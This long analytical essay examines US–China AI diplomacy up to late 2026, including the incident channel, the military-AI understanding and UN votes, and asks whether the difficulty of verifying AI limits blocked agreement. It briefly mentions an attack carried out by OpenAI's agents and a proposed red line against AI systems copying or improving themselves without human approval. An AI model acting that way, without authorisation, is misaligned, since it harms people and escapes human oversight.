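The US and China had plenty of disputes besides verification before the summit. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a Reuters article, lists access to chips, the regulation of AI and American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models, but not monitoring. Security experts from both countries had proposed red lines around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. None of these would have limited how capable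 either country's models could become.

On 24 September, the day he received Xi, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This suggested some openness to setting boundaries, but Xi did not say what the boundaries should be or how anyone would check them.

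The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry then published separate accounts of the results. Both included the incident channel and a dialogue on AI in November, and the ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. The White House said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits", but Berkowitz pointed out that it did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology in general, but Guo was still calling it "AI" two days later. Guo said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

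### Shenzhen, November 2026

At a dinner in New York on 11 November, Bessent said that American officials would discuss "super intelligence" with China at their next meeting, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. They hoped to build a channel for the two countries to notify each other of risks and to exchange views on standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"事宜* (2026). This suggests that the incident channel the two governments had announced seven weeks earlier was not yet complete.

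It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place separately from the talks in Shenzhen, which may have replaced it. By early December, neither government was known to have announced a separate meeting or published results from one.

US–China relations over technology worsened just before the summit. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive groups, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

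Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The phrase "minimum guardrails", which some headlines reported as an agreement, comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said the two leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). No joint text containing the phrase is publicly known. Trump's description sounds more like a shared attitude than an agreement.

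The understanding on military AI is more specific, though the details come from Bessent. He said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two parts of his description do not quite match, because a rule covering all military decisions would affect a drone that selects its own targets, but a rule covering only major actions might not. Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

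### What reasons did officials give for stopping there?

As far as the public record shows, the talks never reached a proposal that needed monitoring. Officials' explanations of why the talks went no further are therefore more useful evidence.

| Reason | Who gave it | Would reliable verification have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down would help China catch up | Trump | Partly. China would have to slow down too under a verified joint limit |
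| Regulation could hamper innovation | Trump | No |
| America's lead is its best defence against dangerous Chinese models | Bessent | Mostly not. A limit on new models would leave China's existing ones in use |
| Washington wants a monopoly on AI and restricts chips to hold China back | Chinese government | No |
| The United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance | Chinese foreign ministry | No |

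Trump's argument about China catching up comes closest to the verification reply, since he feared that the United States would slow down while China did not. But he was responding to calls for American companies to slow down, and a limit on the United States alone would help China however well it was monitored. The verification reply concerns a limit on both countries, which could even preserve the American lead if it were reliable, because neither side would be allowed to race ahead.

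Trump is not publicly known to have said that he would accept a joint limit if China allowed inspections. This matters because the offer would have been politically convenient: a president who does not want a limit can propose strict inspections, wait for the other side to refuse, and blame its secrecy. President Reagan's slogan "trust, but verify" let him seek an agreement with Moscow while sounding tough. Trump instead objected to restraint itself. In September he called AI executives' demands for regulation a "hoax" and said the country only needed a strong president, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he again warned against regulation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

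The size of the American lead was also in dispute. The Commerce Department put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in 2026, while the chief executive of Hugging Face said in August that Chinese companies might start to dominate by the end of that year or during the next. A government might want to freeze the contest if it expects to lose its lead soon, but not if it expects to pull further ahead. To Beijing, a limit that preserved an eight-month gap would look much like the American monopoly it complains about. That fits Salib's argument that China would reject a permanent second place, an objection that better inspections would not resolve.

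The Biden administration was less hostile to AI regulation, but it too had a reason unrelated to monitoring to avoid a joint limit. Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in some basic technologies, including advanced chips. Biden's export controls served that goal and didn't require China's agreement.

Xi's position is harder to assess. He spoke in favour of human control and international cooperation, but because the US refused to consider limits, he never had to say which limit China would accept or whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A government can call for restraint without having to restrain itself when its rival is certain to refuse, so Xi's statements are weak evidence that China would have agreed to a verifiable limit.

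### The dispute over access to models

The two sides did disagree about access to AI models, an issue that resembles verification. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society reports that in Washington this argument can sound like pressure to hand over sensitive American technology. Meanwhile, Beijing is more likely to see American AI companies as part of the US national-security system because they work closely with the US government.

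This is a version of the transparency–security trade-off. It became more severe in September 2026, when American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The Chinese embassy had rejected a similar accusation in April as "baseless". A tester who can ask a model enough questions could also train a copy on the answers, so even access that reveals nothing about the model's inner workings carries some risk.

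American secrecy causes another difficulty. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Officials decide which models the scheme covers with a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a joint agreement used the same threshold, American negotiators could not tell their Chinese counterparts exactly what it was. The secrecy is reasonable, since details of the test could reveal what American cyber forces can do.

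These problems support part of the verification reply, because they suggest that the two governments would have had serious trouble agreeing on terms for inspecting each other's models. However, the known arguments about access concern safety testing and took place mostly among researchers and commentators. There is no public evidence that a negotiator on either side proposed access to models and was refused. Bessent's plan to discuss testing standards could have raised the question of access in Shenzhen, but there is no public record of what happened to that item.

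Asia Society gives more weight to a shortage of suitable institutions. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing frontier models but no power over their release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. So nobody on either side has both expertise and authority. Asia Society predicted that in these conditions an endorsement from the two leaders would produce "a channel rather than a process", which describes fairly well what happened in September.

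Weak institutions would also make verification harder, since inspectors need technical staff and a government that will act on what they find. But governments can create institutions when they want an agreement badly enough. The United States set up its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, during the test-ban talks. The lack of such a body for AI may therefore be partly a sign that neither government was seriously pursuing a limit.

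### Did better verification make the 2026 agreements possible?

Better verification tools are unlikely to explain why the two governments reached more agreements in 2026 than before. The tools improved between 2024 and 2026 but were still immature, and neither the incident channel nor the understanding on military AI relies on them. The two governments could have agreed to both in Geneva in 2024 with the technology of the time.

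Political relations had changed much more. In 2025 the two countries were in a trade war. By the end of September 2026 they had extended a trade truce, their leaders had visited each other's capitals, and their trade negotiators had held eight rounds of talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that the AI conversation was "getting caught in the ups and downs" of the wider relationship, as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). The timing of the AI talks fits this description, since they stopped when relations were bad and resumed when the trade talks were going well.

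The two governments also had more to fear from AI by 2026. OpenAI's agents had recently carried out their attack, and both governments were worried about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Chinese policy documents listed finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as vulnerable. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said before the September summit that the main aim of talking to China was to avoid "shared risks". A frightening incident can make governments more interested in a hotline, but it doesn't make a limit on AI development easier to monitor.

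The race-framing claim does not explain the timing well either, because leaders had not stopped describing AI as a race. Trump became warmer towards Xi but continued to say that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the interview where Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He argued that the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". Leaders can evidently describe AI as a race and still agree on rules to prevent accidents, though this does not show that they could agree to slow the race down.

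### Do the agreements fall below the level where verification matters?

The incident channel and the Lima statement needed little or no checking, as we would expect if the difficulty of verification had blocked other agreements. But they also required little of either government, so the same pattern would appear if the two governments did not want limits.

The understanding on military AI fits the pattern less well. A country might gain from breaking it, because a weapon that does not wait for a human decision can react faster. Its rival could not see from outside whether a human had approved an attack. By Fearon's reasoning, a government should hesitate to accept a promise it cannot check. The two presidents could accept this one probably because it was so vague. Neither has publicly defined a "major" military action or how much a person must do to count as involved, so each can decide for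 itself what the promise requires. Negotiators who tried to turn the understanding into precise rules would immediately face the difficulty that Harack and colleagues described in verifying AI weapons.

Future talks could show more clearly whether verification is the obstacle. If the two governments began to draft precise rules and then got stuck on how to check them, that explanation would gain real support. If they never tried to define the rules, a lack of interest would be the more likely obstacle. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

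### Could officials have dropped the idea before the talks began?

As Fearon noted, governments that expect monitoring to fail may never seriously negotiate. For example, an American official might have suggested a cap on training compute in 2023 or 2024, heard from the intelligence agencies that they could not monitor it, and dropped the idea without mentioning it to China. The public record would then look as it does now, with no proposal and no dispute.

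This is a good reason not to treat the public silence as proof that verification was unimportant, but no public evidence shows that it happened. Under Trump, an official who privately worried about monitoring would have had no need to raise it, because Trump had publicly rejected limits on AI development before his negotiators met their Chinese counterparts in September. The argument is more plausible for the Biden administration, which was more open to rules on AI. But Biden's officials went into the Geneva talks without seeking specific results and were already using export controls to hold back China's progress.

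Internal records could settle the matter, but most will stay closed for years. The public can start requesting records from Biden's White House in January 2030, five years after he left office. A president can keep some categories closed for 12 years, in this case until 2037, and classified papers may stay secret longer. Records from Trump's second term will become available at least four years after Biden's. Under Chinese law, state archives generally open after 25 years, with exceptions for sensitive material, so papers on the Geneva talks are unlikely to appear before 2049. Former officials may talk sooner, although their accounts will be selective.

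The most useful document would be an American or Chinese assessment, written before one of these meetings, of whether the government could monitor a cap on training. If it recommended dropping the cap because monitoring was impossible, the verification reply would have the direct evidence it now lacks. If it rejected the cap because the United States would lose its lead, or because China would stay in second place, that would point to a conflict of interests that inspectors could not have resolved.

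## What happened to AI measures that needed little or no verification?

By January 2021, researchers had published a detailed list of AI measures that needed no checking, such as hotlines, but the United States and China did not agree with each other on any of them until November 2024. If the difficulty of verification was the main obstacle between the two governments, they should have agreed on such measures early.

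### What did researchers propose?

The earliest proposals came from specialists in military affairs, who worried that AI might help start a war by accident. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that governments borrow the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, also called for such measures between the United States and China, including on military AI, and gave the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as an example.

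Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out a longer list in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They offered these ideas for discussion and did not endorse any of them:

- **Human control of nuclear launches.** Nuclear powers would promise never to let a machine trigger a launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders.
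- **Rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles.** Countries would agree on how their drones and robotic ships should behave near foreign forces, and give notice before sending them into disputed areas. Nobody outside can read a drone's code, but a ship's crew can see what the drone does.
- **Markings.** Paint, lights or radio signals would show how much a vehicle can do without a human. This works only if countries have good reasons to mark their vehicles truthfully.
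- **Openness about testing.** Armed forces would publish how they test AI systems, but not what the systems can do.
- **Joint civilian research on AI safety.** The model is the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.
- **A code of conduct.** Governments would agree on written principles for military AI, which need not be legally binding.

Some of these measures would largely enforce themselves. For example, a country could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing which side of the road you will drive on, because other drivers have good reason to believe you and to do the same.

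By 2023 researchers were paying more attention to general-purpose models, and that year OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported the workshop's proposals, which included crisis hotlines, a shared record of AI incidents, and watermarks that would help a government tell a fake video of a foreign leader from a real one. Experts from different countries could also test models together, or act out a crisis to see where it might go wrong. Companies could carry out many of these measures themselves.

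Some of the workshop's proposals would need checking. One was for developers to publish "system cards", documents that describe what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Outsiders would struggle to confirm the results, because a card often describes an early version of the model that the public cannot use. Shoker and colleagues warn that a rival might exaggerate or understate what its models can do. The participants also could not agree on what should count as an "incident".

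Two later proposals were written specifically for the US–China relationship. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) was written for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman looked for options that President Trump might accept. Because Trump opposed rules that would burden American companies, they recommended a dialogue on military AI rather than commercial AI. They also recommended putting AI on the agenda of a meeting between Trump and Xi and including more engineers in unofficial talks.

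In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren proposed regular meetings to agree on definitions, exchange information about risks, set up a procedure for reporting incidents, and review those incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The model is not entirely encouraging, since dangerous encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft have continued.

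Meanwhile, scientists from both countries were issuing statements from "Track II" meetings, in which experts talk without representing their governments. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification. Another series, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has produced a shared glossary of AI terms.

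Unofficial and semi-official US–China dialogues on AI are easy to hold because they commit nobody to anything, but this also limits what they can achieve. Camp and Bachman cite a 2024 count of eight such dialogues since 2022, of which only two focused on the safety of frontier models.

### Which international texts did each government support?

Many governments have signed or voted on statements about AI since 2023. The table lists the main ones that both the United States and China could have supported. None is legally binding or provides for inspections.

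| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague (February 2023) | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (November 2023) | Joined | Joined |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI (November 2023) | Joined | Did not join |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI (March 2024) | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries (July 2024) | Supported | Sponsored |
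| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul (September 2024) | Joined | Did not join |
| Paris summit statement on inclusive AI (February 2025) | Did not join | Joined |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (December 2025) | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI (December 2025) | Against | In favour |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña (February 2026) | Did not join | Did not join |
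| UN vote on a scientific panel on AI (February 2026) | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi summit declaration on AI (February 2026) | Joined | Joined |

Of the 13 texts, both governments supported five, just one supported another five, and neither supported three. Each government's choices follow a fairly clear pattern.

The United States supported all six texts from 2023 and 2024, under Biden, but only one of the seven since Trump returned to office. Texts from both periods needed little or no verification, so the difficulty of verification cannot explain the drop in support.

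China supported all six texts on civilian AI but only two of the seven on military AI. It declined to join the American Political Declaration. According to a summary published by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, the declaration's measures include rigorous testing and senior review of the riskiest uses. DefenseScoop reported that close to 60 countries had joined by October 2024. Camp and Bachman suggest that China may not have wanted to limit its military options. A government might also refuse such limits because it could not check whether others were keeping them, but China is not publicly known to have given this reason.

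The civilian texts required very little. A government could sign *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) without changing anything it was doing. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response, and they accepted that approaches might differ according to "national circumstances".

#### Why did they refuse?

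The reasons governments gave in public had little to do with verification. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States explained its opposition by saying the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI. The UN's scientific panel was only going to write reports, but an American diplomat called it "a significant overreach", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

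Klare connects the votes to Trump's description of AI as a race for global dominance. If Klare is right, the votes support the race-framing claim. But the Trump administration's dislike of UN disarmament texts could also explain them. The United States voted against texts unrelated to AI on the same day, 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that the United States was one of two countries to oppose a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and one of three to oppose a resolution on confidence-building measures in space.

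The vote on nuclear command is the most puzzling. The resolution demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained. Britain and France also voted against it, although both had made a similar commitment in 2022.

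*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the governments' reasons. The United States, Britain and France said the text ignored AI's possible benefits in nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. None of them is reported to have objected that nobody could check compliance. They seem to have disliked the wording, or the idea of non-nuclear countries setting rules for them, more than the principle of human control.

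UN votes don't reliably predict what the United States and China will accept from each other. In November 2026, less than a year after voting against the resolution on military AI, the Trump administration reached an understanding with China on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

### How long did the bilateral proposals wait?

The table shows how much time passed between the publication of five proposals and an agreement between the two governments. Earlier versions of some of these ideas may exist, so the waits could be longer.

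| Proposal | Published | Position in December 2026 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | January 2021 | Agreed in November 2024 | 3 years 10 months |
| Hotline for incidents involving general-purpose AI | August 2023 | Announced in September 2026, not known to be working | 3 years 1 month |
| Principles for military AI | January 2021 | Vague understanding in November 2026 | 5 years 10 months |
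| Rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles | January 2021 | No agreement | Almost 6 years so far |
| Joint research on AI safety | January 2021 | No joint government programme publicly known | Almost 6 years so far |

These are long waits for measures that required so little, but they have precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union took about five years to negotiate the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They set up their hotline much faster, within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis, because both governments had seen during the crisis why they needed one.

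The waits are also much shorter if we count from the first known official request instead of from a think tank's report, which is not a government offer. In May 2024, an American official publicly invited China to promise human control of nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed six months later. On 20 September 2026, Bessent announced the American proposal for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments announced the incident channel within a week. There may have been earlier requests in private, but on the public record, most of the delay came before either government had asked the other for anything.

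This is a problem for the verification reply, at least as an explanation of why the two governments had not reached even modest agreements before November 2024. The reply's defenders have several answers.

### Are declarations only cheap talk?

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. Listeners learn little from such a statement when the speaker has a reason to mislead. If a sincere government and an insincere one would both sign a declaration, nobody can tell from the signature which kind of government signed it. On this view, Washington and Beijing neglected declarations because the lack of verification made them worthless.

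A signature can give some evidence of sincerity even when nobody can check compliance, as long as an insincere government is less likely to sign. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China sincerely intends to keep a promise. If China would sign whether or not it was sincere, its signature leaves the estimate at 50%. But suppose signing has some drawback for China, such as criticism from its own generals, so that an insincere China would sign only 60% of the time while a sincere one would always sign. After China signs, the chance that it is sincere rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%.

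The cheap-talk argument does rest on verification, and it explains why a declaration would do little to reassure a rival. It does not explain why governments refused to make declarations. A government has no reason to vote against a text that imposes no burden and changes nothing. The governments that refused expected the texts to have consequences. The United States opposed several of them because it thought they might lead to something it disliked, and RSIS similarly concludes that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations about their own behaviour.

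Unverified statements can also be useful when both sides want the same outcome. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a malfunctioning drone to start a war, so each has a reason to tell the truth about how its drones will behave. An agreed rule also makes it easier to complain about a violation. An article in Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no rules other countries could accuse the liar of breaking.

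In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) gives a good answer to the cheap-talk argument. He accepts that American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously". But he argues that a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Bluffing is difficult when the other side can ask how a test works and what the results were.

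To continue the example, suppose that 90% of governments working seriously on a risk could answer such questions well, but only 30% of other governments could. A good answer would raise the estimated probability that a government is working seriously on the risk from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how talks can provide evidence without inspections. The evidence is still limited, since officials may understand a danger and decide to accept it. Sheehan makes the same point and recommends such talks for learning about the other side's safety work, not for enforcing a deal.

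### Could an exchange of information expose secrets?

Exchanging information can also be dangerous, even when nobody has to verify anything. If American scientists showed their Chinese counterparts how to test whether a model can design a virus, they might also reveal what a model needs to know to design one, which could help someone build that capability.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether working together in each of four research areas might make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

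| Area | Example | A danger of working together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | A rival could hide a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries could push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing power for safety research | A rival could use it to build more capable models |
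| Safety testing | Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | The tests could reveal secret knowledge about weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that cooperation would be easier on verification methods and shared procedures than in other areas. Writing down procedures that both sides already know reveals very little. Research on verification can start with claims that both sides already understand, and publishing the designs would make hidden flaws easier to find.

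Military cooperation on safety has a further drawback. Horowitz and Scharre point out that if the United States helped China test its military AI, China's weapons would become more reliable and therefore more effective. American officials would have to decide whether that worried them more than the risk of a malfunction.

Governments have sometimes judged this kind of help worth giving. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a nuclear weapon. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made an AI model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, it would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

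The fear of exposing secrets is a good explanation for the lack of joint testing of dangerous capabilities. Verification raises a related problem, because inspections involve the same trade-off between transparency and security, but this fear would remain an obstacle even if each side fully trusted the other to keep its promises. It doesn't explain why the two governments took so long to set up a hotline or agree on what an AI incident is, since neither requires anyone to reveal how a model works. It also hasn't stopped academics from working together. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of Americans who work on AI safety.

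### Would a pledge bind only the honest side?

Democracies may be more likely than other states to keep promises that nobody can check. Horowitz and Scharre explain that democracies often have internal procedures to make sure officials comply. If the United States and China both promised to limit some military use of AI, American lawyers might enforce the limit while Chinese commanders quietly ignored it.

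This argument rests on verification, because the honest side could protect itself if it detected cheating in time. It works well against a code of conduct that requires countries to give up something useful, but is much weaker when a government would do what it promises even without an agreement. The United States wants humans to control its nuclear weapons for its own safety, whatever China does. Horowitz and Scharre therefore conclude that checking on other countries "may not be a necessary precondition" for such a commitment, and that cheating by one country would do the others relatively little harm.

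The United States wrote the Political Declaration on military AI and accepted its terms without China. This does not fit very well either with the argument that governments avoided such declarations for fear of being the only honest party, since that fear should have made the United States especially reluctant. The later American refusals came from an administration that objected to international governance in general.

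Rules can also fail when everyone can see who is breaking them. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare governed how warships could stop and seize merchant ships. Submarines could not follow these rules without surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so navies began to sink merchant ships without warning. The violations were obvious, so better monitoring would not have saved the rules. A rule for autonomous drones could collapse in the same way if drones that broke it won more battles.

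### Did small steps seem pointless without a checkable goal?

Confidence-building measures are often meant to lead to larger agreements. Officials who thought that no government could ever verify a limit on AI development might have seen little point in starting with a hotline. The difficulty of verification would then have held back the small measures indirectly, even though none of them required verification.

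This is possible, but the small measures were worth having on their own. Washington and Moscow did not need a nuclear test ban to benefit from their hotline. India and China have agreed on rules of conduct for their disputed border without settling where the border is. Those rules did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the two armies mostly avoided using firearms, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced deaths.

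People who support modest measures on AI also tend to see them as useful in themselves. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said of the American proposal in September 2026 that it did not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they had weaknesses in common (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two governments then announced the incident channel although they were no closer to a verifiable limit on development.

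If officials had wanted such a limit and thought verification was the only obstacle, joint research on verification would also have been an obvious first step. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements, and this helped later negotiations. Bucknall and colleagues think similar work on AI would be relatively safe, and the scientists who met in Venice had already asked for more research on verification. Neither government is publicly known to have proposed a joint programme to the other. Their inaction is easier to understand if they were not seeking a limit, though they may have thought the research would take too long.

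Small measures might also go unused. Shoker and colleagues discuss China's refusal to take an American call after the 2023 balloon incident, and suggest that a hotline works only if both sides agree on what the dangers are and believe that talking reduces them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system was easily achievable but might not be used effectively. He also noted that it left out private companies, which build the models and would often be the first to know about an incident. These are reasonable grounds for giving a hotline low priority, but they concern political habits and missing participants, not verification.

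### Did officials lack time or expertise?

AI was a minor subject in US–China diplomacy until recently. It was first on the agenda of a meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Most participants in unofficial talks had foreign policy or military backgrounds, and few were engineers. System cards might have helped officials understand the models, but they often appeared on websites for programmers, in language that outsiders found hard to follow.

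This explanation implies that something other than verification held back agreement. It fits the early delays quite well. In January 2021 few senior officials in either country were worried about AI systems acting on their own, so it would have been surprising if they had quickly adopted a think tank's proposals. The two presidents took only a year to agree on the nuclear statement after agreeing to hold talks in November 2023.

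Lack of expertise cannot have been the whole problem even then. The Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024 represented six state and party bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. The Biden administration had already persuaded dozens of countries to join its declaration on military AI, so it could also have written a two-page agreement on whom to call about an AI accident.

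The explanation is weakest after January 2025. By then Horowitz and Scharre's list of options was four years old, and the two governments could build on the nuclear statement. The new administration did not need more time or expertise to continue its predecessor's work, but it ended the Geneva channel and later voted against a resolution much like one the United States had supported a year before.

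## Is the verification problem independent of the race framing?

The verification reply assumes that a limit on AI would have been equally hard to check whatever leaders said about China. But governments decide how much proof to demand and which monitoring tools to pay for, and talk of a race could affect both decisions. Politicians can also cite verification to avoid an agreement that they dislike for other reasons. The two explanations could therefore be related in at least three ways:

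| Account | What it claims | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent barrier** | Neither government could get enough evidence of compliance, and friendlier language would not have helped | Officials wanted a limit and dropped it on technical advice, or the same disputes arise between governments on good terms |
| **Aggravated barrier** | Race framing made verification harder by raising the standard of proof, discouraging research or making monitoring look hostile | Demands for proof rise and fall with the rhetoric while the technology stays the same |
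| **Pretext** | Officials opposed a limit for other reasons and blamed verification | Officials still refuse after someone solves the problem, or give different reasons in private |

Verification can be both a real obstacle to an agreement and a pretext for rejecting one. Opponents of an agreement can blame verification more easily when it really is difficult, and one government may contain both officials who fear cheating and officials who do not want a deal on any terms.

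### How much proof is enough?

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied negotiations on nuclear testing from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. She found that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made a stable agreement harder to reach. Daley applies her work to AI, where politicians would also have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept.

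One argument in the test-ban debate was over whether a country could hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and whether the cavity would contain the explosion. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal to a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a country that got caught.

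The possibility of a hidden data centre could likewise divide people over a treaty even if they agree on all the engineering. An opponent of a cap on training could call it unacceptable that nobody can completely rule out a secret site with 10,000 chips, while a supporter could answer that such a site would need years to exceed a high cap.

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because small-scale cheating would not be worth the political risk and the United States would notice large-scale cheating before it mattered. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a stricter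 test with more emphasis on on-site inspection. Yet Reagan's negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective" in almost the same words earlier officials had used for "adequate", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Under that definition, officials could still disagree about which cheating was significant and how much time they needed to respond.

For AI, the choice of standard could determine whether a cap is verifiable. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations, but only a run ten times larger would give a country an important military advantage. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could break the cap in 29 days, but would need about nine and a half months to complete the larger run. If intelligence agencies took four months to find the site, they would be too late to stop the initial violation but would still have more than five months to stop the larger run.

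Some critics of arms control argued that even small violations mattered, because any breach showed bad faith and ignoring it would invite larger ones. These are reasonable concerns, but monitors who have to catch every violation will also raise more false alarms. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes another group, whose motto came from an American analyst named Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." They wanted proof that the Soviet Union was not cheating anywhere, which no amount of inspection could provide.

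The more a government suspects its rival of cheating, the more verification it needs. Suppose, for example, that monitors would detect a serious violation 90% of the time, never raise false alarms, and have found nothing. Officials who had thought there was a 20% chance that the rival was cheating should now put it at about 2%. Officials who had started at 90% should still put it at 47%. To bring the estimate down to 5%, the first group would need monitors who catch 79% of violations, and the second would need monitors who catch 99.4%.

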